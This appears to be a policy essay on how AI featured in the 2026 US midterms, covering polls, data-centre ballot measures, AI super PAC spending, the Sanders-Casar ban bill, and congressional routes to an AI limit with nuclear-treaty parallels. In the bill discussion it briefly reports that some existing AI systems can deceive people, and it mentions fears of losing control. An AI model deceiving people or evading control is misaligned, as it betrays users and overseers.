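A senator considering an AI treaty would want to know how many constituents would vote on the issue, as well as what they thought of it. The nuclear freeze was popular in polls, but Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, still won re-election easily in 1984. The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent issue, so they are a useful test of whether AI matters more to voters than the freeze did.

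### Why politicians can ignore a large majority

Suppose that 70% of a state's voters want a strict limit on AI and 30% do not. Among those who want the limit, 2% care enough to vote against a senator who opposes it, while 10% of the others care enough to vote against a senator who supports it, perhaps because they work in the industry. A senator who opposes the limit risks losing the votes of 1.4% of the electorate, and one who supports it risks losing 3%. With a 70–30 split, a senator risks fewer votes by siding with the minority whenever its members are more than about 2.3 times as likely as the majority to vote on the issue.

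Most people also get few chances to vote on AI. They choose between candidates who differ on taxes, immigration and much else, and who may both say they want AI to be safe. A company that dislikes a candidate's position on AI can spend its money on that issue alone.

Opinion can still matter before it changes any votes, because politicians may fear that an opponent will use the issue against them in the next election, as Reagan's advisers feared with the nuclear freeze movement. When a question appears on the ballot by itself, people can vote on it without giving up anything else they want, so a weakly held opinion counts as much as a strong one.

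### How much AI weighed in November

In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts chose AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). Figures in other surveys were as high as about 40%, mostly because the questions were different. The table draws on a July survey by the news company Puck (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), and AP-NORC polling reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Sanders and Catalini's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026).

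| Date | Question | AI | Living costs or the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Staff name the three issues that will matter most to voters | 6% | 93% |
| July | Voters name the most important issue facing the country | 2% | 29% |
| July | Voters name the two most important issues | 4% | 45% |
| October | Adults say which issues are among the most important to their vote | 35% | 85% |
| October | Voters say which subjects should be high priorities for Congress | About 40% | About 80% |

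The October polls let people call any number of issues important, so 35% is not the share who would choose a candidate based on AI. The July figures are probably closer to that share, because voters who rank AI fifth will seldom abandon a candidate they agree with on the first four issues. The July figures may still miss some of AI's influence, since someone who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably have answered "cost of living".

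Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the election, reports that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. This is the most encouraging figure for campaigners and good evidence of which position is popular, but a question about AI alone can't measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues.

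On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining three in ten or so were split among all other issues, including AI, health care, immigration and the war with Iran.

Members of Congress respond to what they think voters care about, and in April only 6% of their senior staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. The staff may have changed their minds by the autumn, when data centres had become much more prominent.

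### Data centres on the ballot

Opinion on data centres changed quickly. A September 2025 Heatmap poll found the public about evenly split, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). A year later, Quinnipiac found 72% against an AI data centre in their own community and 21% in favour. By August, local opposition had "transformed the midterm election landscape" and led Donald Trump to defend the industry, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026).

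On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured restriction in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five other Ohio towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned them completely. All seven votes in Illinois went against data centres, though some were only advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

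Opposition was probably stronger than average in places where a measure reached the ballot. Even so, 40 out of 41 is a remarkable result, and public pressure clearly produced binding limits in some of these votes. But the limits only affect where companies can build, so a company blocked in Piqua can try to build in another county.

The reasons people gave also had little to do with dangerous AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* adds noise, property values and water. A company could satisfy many of these people by building quieter sites and paying for its own power, and still develop more capable systems.

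Exit polls are the best evidence on whether data centres affected votes for candidates. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. Most voters who opposed having one nearby backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For these voters, at least, party mattered more than opposition to data centres.

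### What the AI money bought

Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate contests. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites this total from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two main networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

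More than a quarter of the money went into one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose a candidate who wanted less regulation, though Leading the Future could still claim to have punished a legislator for regulating AI.

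The networks were much more cautious in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone into contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

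The table lists the AI money in nine races, with most figures taken from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The table leaves out the larger sums from cryptocurrency groups, including more than $64 million in the Ohio Senate race.

| Race | AI group and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
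| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
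| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |

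Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, paid for an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general-election race. The winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Spending that doesn't win elections can still influence legislators who fear being the next target. They have less reason to fear that after the midterms, but Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left.

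### AI's effect and the swing to the Democrats

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. This is plausible for some close contests, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Trump was unpopular for reasons that had little to do with AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 61% of voters disapproved of his performance.

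That poll also allows a rough check on whether AI was drawing voters to the Democrats. Voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%, a lead of 13 points, and wanted Democrats to control the House by 51% to 39%, a lead of 12. The party's lead on health care was 24 points. If AI had been drawing voters, one would expect the Democrats' lead on it to exceed their general lead by more than a point. Many people with no firm view of either party's AI policy may have named the party they already preferred.

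An October poll by Ipsos (2026) for ABC News and the Washington Post asked which party people trusted more on 13 issues and allowed "neither" as an answer. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the highest share for "neither" on any issue. A movement for limits could see that 49% as people either party might win over, but they had no obvious way to vote for what they wanted.

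In the July survey, 2 per cent of voters called AI the most important issue, which allows a crude upper estimate of its effect. If all of them had switched their vote from a Republican to a Democrat, the national margin would have moved by 4 points, half of the Democrats' 8-point lead among likely voters in the October poll. Many of them were presumably Democrats already, so the real effect was probably much smaller, unless data centres changed many votes among people who put living costs first. Even a one-point shift could decide a close race, though.

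The Ohio Senate race is the best evidence for a larger effect. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, made data centres central to his campaign and called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, and voters who opposed a data centre in their community supported him. But CBS News (2026) found that he also led by wide margins among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. These groups overlap, and the exit poll doesn't show how many people would have voted for Husted if Brown had never mentioned data centres.

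The results for AI-funded candidates fit the general swing too. In the nine races above, Democrats won everywhere except Nebraska, where the losing candidate was an independent. It made little difference whether the money came from people who wanted more regulation or less. The pro-safeguards network supported Marques in his primary, and he still lost. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without a fight over data centres, or interview the same voters before and after they learned where the candidates stood.

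### The Senate vote of 2025 and the companies' slowdown

Most of the policy response to concern about AI came before the midterms, and the new Congress does not take office until January 2027. The election could therefore have influenced these decisions only if politicians were anticipating it.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws. Its supporters had first proposed a ten-year block. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, credits Maria Cantwell with stopping the provision, though she and the Republican Marsha Blackburn led the push to remove it together. The vote left states free to pass binding laws but did not itself limit any company.

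Public support for regulation probably helped remove the provision, as did governors and attorneys general of both parties, who did not want to lose their powers. Senators also wanted to protect their own states' laws. The margin exaggerates the strength of feeling, because even the provision's main supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Supporters of AI rules also had the advantage of only needing to block a proposal.

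In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in its AI development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would slow down too. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) places these decisions in the context of growing public concern. Neither decision is binding, so either company can speed up again when it chooses. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which is the usual reason a leader ends a voluntary limit.

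Public pressure may have contributed, but there is better evidence of pressure from inside the industry. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month over what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher at the company publicly put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%. The companies' statements then influenced the political debate, acting as an elite cue in favour of limits. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders admitted to losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems.

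### The senators' letter and the Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, the day before President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, Cantwell and 16 other Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the most advanced AI models. They wanted it to cover standards for development and testing, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems and technical means of verification, but they did not ask for a pause or a ban.

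The letter doesn't oblige anyone to act. It was an easy way for senators to take a popular position six weeks before an election, though the passages the committee published mention safety incidents but not voters. The letter also can't have put AI on the summit's agenda, because the senators began by citing reports that the administration already planned to discuss it.

On the same day Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Congress has not passed it, but it would be binding if it did. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes its main provisions:

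- **Ban.** Nobody could develop superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity.
- **Precursors.** The ban also covers systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions.
- **Pause.** Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules.
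- **Approval.** Companies would submit plans to the department before development and need its final approval before releasing a system to the public.
- **Diplomacy.** The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

The precursor clause could apply to much less than superintelligence, since some existing systems can already deceive people. The bill would also restrict American companies before seeking agreements with other countries. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

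Favourable polls may have made the bill less risky to propose, but its sponsors, two committed progressives, could well have proposed it anyway. There is little sign so far that public pressure has won over politicians who weren't already sympathetic. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and had called for an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

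### Trump, Xi and the White House Accord

Trump publicly opposed limits on AI. At the United Nations on 22 September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general, would win. Later that week he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which obliges the two governments to talk but does not limit what either can build. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

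Trump had been promising to win the AI race, so his willingness to discuss AI's risks could be a response to public concern. It could also reflect a desire for better relations with China during trade negotiations, or both governments' interest in avoiding accidents. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of why hawkish presidents get treaties approved more easily, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

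Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after the election. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of their understanding on military AI suggests a narrow commitment to keep humans involved in "major military" operations. He said competition between the two countries would not affect it. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, according to AsiaOne.

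Public pressure probably doesn't explain the Shenzhen understanding. In November 2024, when few voters were thinking about AI, Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The armed forces of both countries also have their own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with import duties among the issues still unresolved.

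The domestic response came closest to what voters had told pollsters they wanted. On 29 September, five weeks before the election, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

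Of all the federal steps in 2026, the accord is the one public pressure most plausibly helped produce. Large majorities wanted safety standards, and a president who opposed slowing down could offer a version of them without giving up the race. The White House set deadlines a month after the vote, which suggests the accord was more than an election gesture, although the White House may have been thinking about the incoming Democratic Congress. The companies also had reasons to prefer a voluntary arrangement to a law. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but faces no statutory penalty, and auditors and safety teams do not limit how capable a system may be.

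Public alarm about AI, like the nuclear freeze movement, has been followed by talks with the rival and promises at home, but no binding national limit. The evidence that public pressure caused the talks is weaker for AI. Historians can read what Reagan's officials wrote to one another about the freeze, but no comparable record of Trump's decisions is public yet.

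## Could an AI limit get through Congress?

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, according to Greene (2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). That total includes two independents who sit with the party (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Alaska certified the last undecided race, won by Peltola, on 23 November (Gooding 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). If all 100 senators voted and all 56 in the Democratic majority supported an AI treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes.

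### Where eleven Republicans might come from

The 11 Republican votes needed are a quarter of the party's 44 senators. New START won 13 of the 39 Republicans who voted in 2010, or a third, so the target is not absurd. But only one of those 13, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, will still be in the Senate. The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, quoted in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), expects her to be "pretty much the only plausible Republican" to join Democrats on most bills.

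An AI limit may fare differently from most bills because Republican voters favour many controls on AI. In 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to a federal evaluation programme. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won his primary with money from Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards. Hawley and Ricketts are also hawks on China. Hawley has proposed cutting off American AI research and trade with the country, and Ricketts has pushed to keep advanced chips away from it. Their records suggest they might vote for a domestic safety law, but are a much weaker guide to how they would vote on a treaty with Beijing. If they did endorse one, other Republicans would have good reason to think it safe, but its supporters would still need at least eight more votes.

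A Republican who won't vote for a treaty can still help it pass by missing the vote, because the Constitution requires approval from two-thirds of the senators present. If four Republicans stayed away, the treaty would need 64 votes, and eight Republican votes would be enough.

A president also cannot count on all 56 Democrats. Some might reject an agreement as too weak, and others from states that voted for Donald Trump might reject a strict one.

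The new majority will at least control the Committee on Foreign Relations and the Senate's timetable, both of which often hold up treaties. But senators can't approve a treaty that the president hasn't sent them, and Trump, who opposes limits on AI, is in office until January 2029. If he changed his mind, Republican votes would probably be easy to find, since no more than six senators voted against any of the main security treaties that Republican presidents submitted. Finding the 11 votes would therefore be hard mainly for a Democratic president, who could not take office before 2029, after the 2028 elections had changed the Senate again.

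### How small a blocking minority can be

The 34 senators from the 17 least populous states could stop any treaty. Those states had 24.6 million of the country's 331.4 million people in the 2020 census, or 7.4%. They range from Wyoming, with about 577,000 people, to Mississippi, with just under 3 million.

About half of those 34 senators will be Democrats or their allies in January, so it is more realistic to count the 34 Republicans from the least populous states. If each senator represents half of their state's people, a Republican blocking minority could represent about 15% of the population. All 44 Republicans represent about 35%.

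These percentages include all residents, whatever their opinions. In the Maryland survey, 71% of people in the most Republican states favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons. A senator from one of these states who blocked an AI treaty might therefore be opposing most voters at home as well as most of the country.

### An AI treaty the United States has already signed

The closest thing the United States has to a pending AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Joe Biden's administration signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. By October 2026 the United States had not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Neither Biden nor Trump appears to have sent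 it to the Senate.

Other governments have also been slow. The database lists 20 countries and the European Union as signatories, but only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe 2026). According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so all three of those are still needed.

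The convention commits governments to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit what an AI system can do, and China has not signed it. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's obligations, as Norway has chosen to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. Ratifying it would require very little of the leading power, yet two years after the signature there is no sign of a Senate vote.

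This is a discouraging start, but it is weak evidence of how a real limit would fare. The presidency changed hands less than five months after the signature, and hardly anyone in the United States is campaigning for the convention. A treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI would have many more opponents, but it would also have supporters who cared about it.

### Approval by both houses

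Richard Nixon got a binding arms limit through Congress in 1972 without needing a two-thirds vote. He signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty went to the Senate in the usual way. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. For this agreement, the State Department recommended asking both houses for a joint resolution, which passes like an ordinary law. The House approved the resolution on 18 August by 330 votes to 7 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*).

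The Senate took longer because Henry Jackson, a Democrat, objected that the freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers. Nixon's officials replied that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and overall technology. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson answered, according to an article in the Congressional Record (1972). He proposed an amendment asking that any permanent treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet ones. The administration accepted it after he dropped a harsher proposal to threaten an end to the agreement over Soviet conduct. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 to 35, and the House accepted the new text by 308 to 4 (Voteview).

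Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September and the agreement took effect on 3 October (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). The whole process took a little over four months, which is fast for an arms agreement.

With margins like these, the agreement would almost certainly have passed as a treaty too, so it doesn't prove that this route can save a limit that 34 senators oppose. It does show that a determined senator can win concessions with a simple majority. Seven years later, SALT II gave both countries equal limits.

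Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, no action under any statute may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or "further affirmative legislation by the Congress". Until Congress amended it in 1994, the rule covered limits of any size. A ban on autonomous weapons would plainly fall under it. A limit on commercial AI might not, because a chatbot is not an armament in the usual sense, although opponents could reply that the armed forces use the same models. Whether the rule covers commercial AI may matter less than it seems, because a limit on private companies would need legislation anyway.

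The Justice Department has also concluded in a legal opinion that Congress can authorise a president to change the country's obligations substantially, even under an existing arms control treaty. Custom is the harder obstacle, since the Senate has insisted on treaties for arms control, as Bill Clinton found over conventional forces in Europe. A Democratic majority that wanted an AI limit could accept one without a treaty, but that would set a precedent that Republican presidents could use for their own agreements.

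### How Congress stopped nuclear tests

Congress can also limit the United States without an international agreement, as it did with nuclear testing in 1992. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in October 1990, and France followed in April 1992 (Congressional Research Service 2002). The United States was still testing underground in Nevada, and President George H. W. Bush wanted to continue. The House had regularly voted to restrict testing, but the restrictions had never won a majority in the Senate.

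In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear testing, which would end if the president certified that Russia or another former Soviet republic had tested. In August the Senate went further, voting 68 to 26 for a nine-month halt, followed by a few years of limited testing and then a complete stop. The sponsors were Mark Hatfield, the Republican who had introduced the freeze resolution with Edward Kennedy ten years earlier, and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell.

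Seventeen Republicans voted for the Senate's nine-month halt to nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The majority was surprisingly large. Before the vote, Sam Nunn, the Democrat whose support Jimmy Carter had tried to win for SALT II, said he would back the halt despite some misgivings. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, called the measure "irresponsible". Aaron Tovish, who was campaigning for a complete test ban, told Spencer (1992), in *Test Ban?*, that his organisation had celebrated with a party.

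The White House had threatened a veto, and the House vote was well short of the two-thirds needed to override one. But the halt's supporters had attached it to a $22 billion bill for energy and water projects, so Bush could not veto the halt without vetoing the whole bill. The bill also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, an enormous particle accelerator under construction in Texas, his home state. He signed the bill on 2 October, a month before he lost the election to Clinton.

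The version of the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment that the Senate passed allowed up to 15 nuclear tests between July 1993 and September 1996, mainly to check that weapons were safe. One test a year could be for reliability if the president declared it necessary and Congress did not object within 60 days. After 30 September 1996 all testing had to stop "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Clinton extended the halt instead of using the tests he was allowed. In 1996 Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid tried to loosen the final ban. Clinton's administration warned that their amendment risked "delaying or derailing" talks on a worldwide test ban (Congressional Record), and the final ban took effect unchanged.

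Campaigners deserve some credit for keeping the idea alive in the House until the Senate was ready. But the Senate majority appeared only after the Cold War had ended and Moscow had stopped testing. Bush was also losing influence over his own party, according to the Los Angeles Times. A movement for AI limits might likewise have to keep a bill ready for years while waiting for a crisis or a weakened president.

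The final ban on American nuclear tests lasted less than two years. Under the law, a test by any foreign country would end the ban, and India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, although senators had mainly been thinking of a different rival. So when the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, no statute prohibited American tests. The old text remains in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, but it no longer forbids anything.

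The United States still did not resume testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that every later president has kept the halt as a matter of policy. One likely reason is that the halt preserves the country's lead, which comes from the 1,054 tests it counts itself as having run and from powerful computers that can simulate more. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other countries would respond to new American tests with their own, giving them a chance to catch up. A company that stopped training more powerful AI would have no comparable store of past results to protect its lead for decades.

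Like Reagan's observance of the SALT II limits, this halt depends on the president. In autumn 2025, Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons and that nobody was sure whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. If he meant explosions, the 1992 law could not have stopped him.

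### A similar law for AI

Congress could copy the 1992 law by forbidding American companies to train AI above a stated level of ability unless China did so first. Senators who distrust China could vote for this limit because China could not exploit it for long. The escape clause in the 1992 law may partly explain why 68 senators voted to stop testing that year, while only 48 voted for the 1999 treaty, which would have stopped the same tests. Another reason is that Republicans had gained seats by then and their leaders opposed the treaty.

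The nuclear tests restricted by the 1992 law were an easier target, though, because the government carried them out with money from Congress. AI companies have their own money and mostly private customers, so Congress would have to write a prohibition, set penalties and assign an agency to enforce it. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a whole department. Congress could more easily use a spending bill to stop the Pentagon and other agencies from buying systems above the limit, but that probably wouldn't restrain the companies.

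The escape clause would also need more careful wording than it got in 1992. A law that lapsed when anyone abroad exceeded the limit might end because of a laboratory in a country that was no threat to the United States. The House version of 1992 avoided this by naming the rival and having the president certify what it had done. But a president who disliked an AI limit could certify, on the day the law took effect, that China had exceeded it. Congress could reverse that decision only with another law, which the president could veto.

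Even an honest president might struggle to know what China was doing. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and governments have had decades to learn how to detect them, yet they still argue about small ones. American officials suspect China of testing in secret by "decoupling", or setting off a device in an underground cavity that muffles the shock. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration blew up chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting such tests (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Training an AI system causes no shock, so officials would have to rely on spies, on signs such as chip purchases and electricity use, or on the finished model, which may appear months after the training.

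Unless China also held back, its best model would reach the American ceiling in about three months by Raschka's estimate, and any further Chinese progress would lift the limit on American companies. The law would then amount to a short pause. That might help it pass, since the United States would risk little more than its present lead, but campaigners who want to prevent superintelligence would gain only a few months.

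### The filibuster and the veto

Opponents of a statute can usually filibuster it, which means prolonging debate to prevent a final vote. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them, seven fewer than for a treaty.

Budget bills are exempt from the filibuster, but Senate rules bar them from including measures that have only an incidental effect on the budget. The Republicans who tried to block state AI laws in 2025 got around this rule by tying the block to federal broadband money. A tax on very large training runs might also qualify, but a plain ban would not.

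Congress has also agreed in advance to vote on some trade agreements, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, without a filibuster. It could do the same for an AI agreement with China, but opponents could filibuster any law setting up that procedure.

Democrats could instead abolish the filibuster by a simple majority vote. They would then need only 51 votes, since Vice President JD Vance would break a 50–50 tie, and could pass a limit without five of their own senators. Greene reports that the party is divided over the idea. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats elected as their leader on 1 December, avoided a question about it that day (Stella 2026, in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

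Changing the filibuster rule would not remove the president's veto. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that Trump could make even the boldest reform ineffective until 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a statute that Trump opposed would need 11 Republican senators, the same number as a treaty, and also two-thirds of the House.

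The table gives the votes each route would need in the new Congress if every member voted and every Democratic senator agreed.

| Route | House votes | Senate votes | Republican senators needed | What the president must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | None, unless it needs a law to carry it out | 67 | 11 | Negotiate, submit and ratify it |
| Agreement approved by both houses | 218 | 60 | 4 | Negotiate it and sign the law approving it |
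| Statute | 218 | 60 | 4 | Sign it |
| Statute, with the filibuster abolished | 218 | 51 | None | Sign it |
| Limit attached to a spending bill | 218 | 60 | 4 | Sign it or reject the whole bill |
| Statute over a veto | 290 | 67 | 11 | Nothing |

Until 2029, a limit attached to a spending bill looks like the best way to put pressure on an unwilling president. Democrats will control both houses, so they can write the bill, and Trump would have to decide whether blocking an AI limit was worth a government shutdown. Bush gave way in 1992, but he lost only a few underground nuclear tests and got a bill he partly wanted. Trump, who has promised to win the AI race, might accept independent testing of the systems the government buys, which goes only a little beyond what companies have already promised him. A halt to more powerful AI would be much harder for him to sign, and the four Republicans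 might refuse to vote for it.

The number of Senate votes needed for an AI limit could fall considerably after the next presidential election. Bernstein thinks the filibuster in its current form will be doomed if a Democrat wins in 2028. With a Democratic majority in both houses, that president could then pass an AI limit, or get an agreement with China approved, with 51 senators. The deciding vote would probably belong to a moderate Democrat instead of the eleventh most willing Republican. A treaty would still need 67 votes. But a later Republican president and Congress could repeal the law just as easily, and Beijing would have to consider that before agreeing to anything in return.

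## Does pressure on one side produce limits on both?

A law that Congress passed without a treaty would bind only American companies. Critics of campaigns for restraint think public pressure is similarly one-sided, because Americans can march, lobby senators and vote a president out, while Chinese citizens have very few such ways to press Xi Jinping. Even if campaigners sincerely ask both countries to stop, these critics argue, only the American government has to respond. The objection matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because the American lead is so short that China could overtake the United States within months of an American pause.

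### The charge against the freeze

Ronald Reagan made this objection in a March 1983 speech, reproduced in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. He called a nuclear freeze "a very dangerous fraud" that would remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate seriously. Some conservatives thought the United States had already tried restraint. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* argued in 1982 that the Soviet Union had been racing for a decade while the United States, until recently, had been cutting back.

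The campaign wanted a mutual halt, which would have bound Moscow too. But the worry about incentives was reasonable, because American voters could press only their own government, and the main thing Congress could do by itself was refuse to fund American weapons.

In November 1982, Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze movement, though he called most of the people in it sincere. Randall Forsberg, who wrote the freeze proposal, thought Reagan's main source was Barron's Reader's Digest article *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, which presented the freeze as a Soviet campaign. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, she replied that she had published the proposal in April 1980, well before the Leonid Brezhnev speech that had supposedly inspired the movement. Two Soviet guests did speak at the movement's 1981 conference, but they were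 unenthusiastic about a freeze and urged the United States to ratify SALT II instead.

The FBI had evidence that the Soviets had tried to influence the peace movement. A White House memo in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) quotes testimony to Congress by Edward O'Malley, an assistant director. He said KGB officers had asked contacts in the movement to help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets, and that American Communists had helped to organise the New York rally of June 1982. But he would not attribute the large turnout to them. Edward Boland, a member of the House committee that heard him, said the hearings produced no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement.

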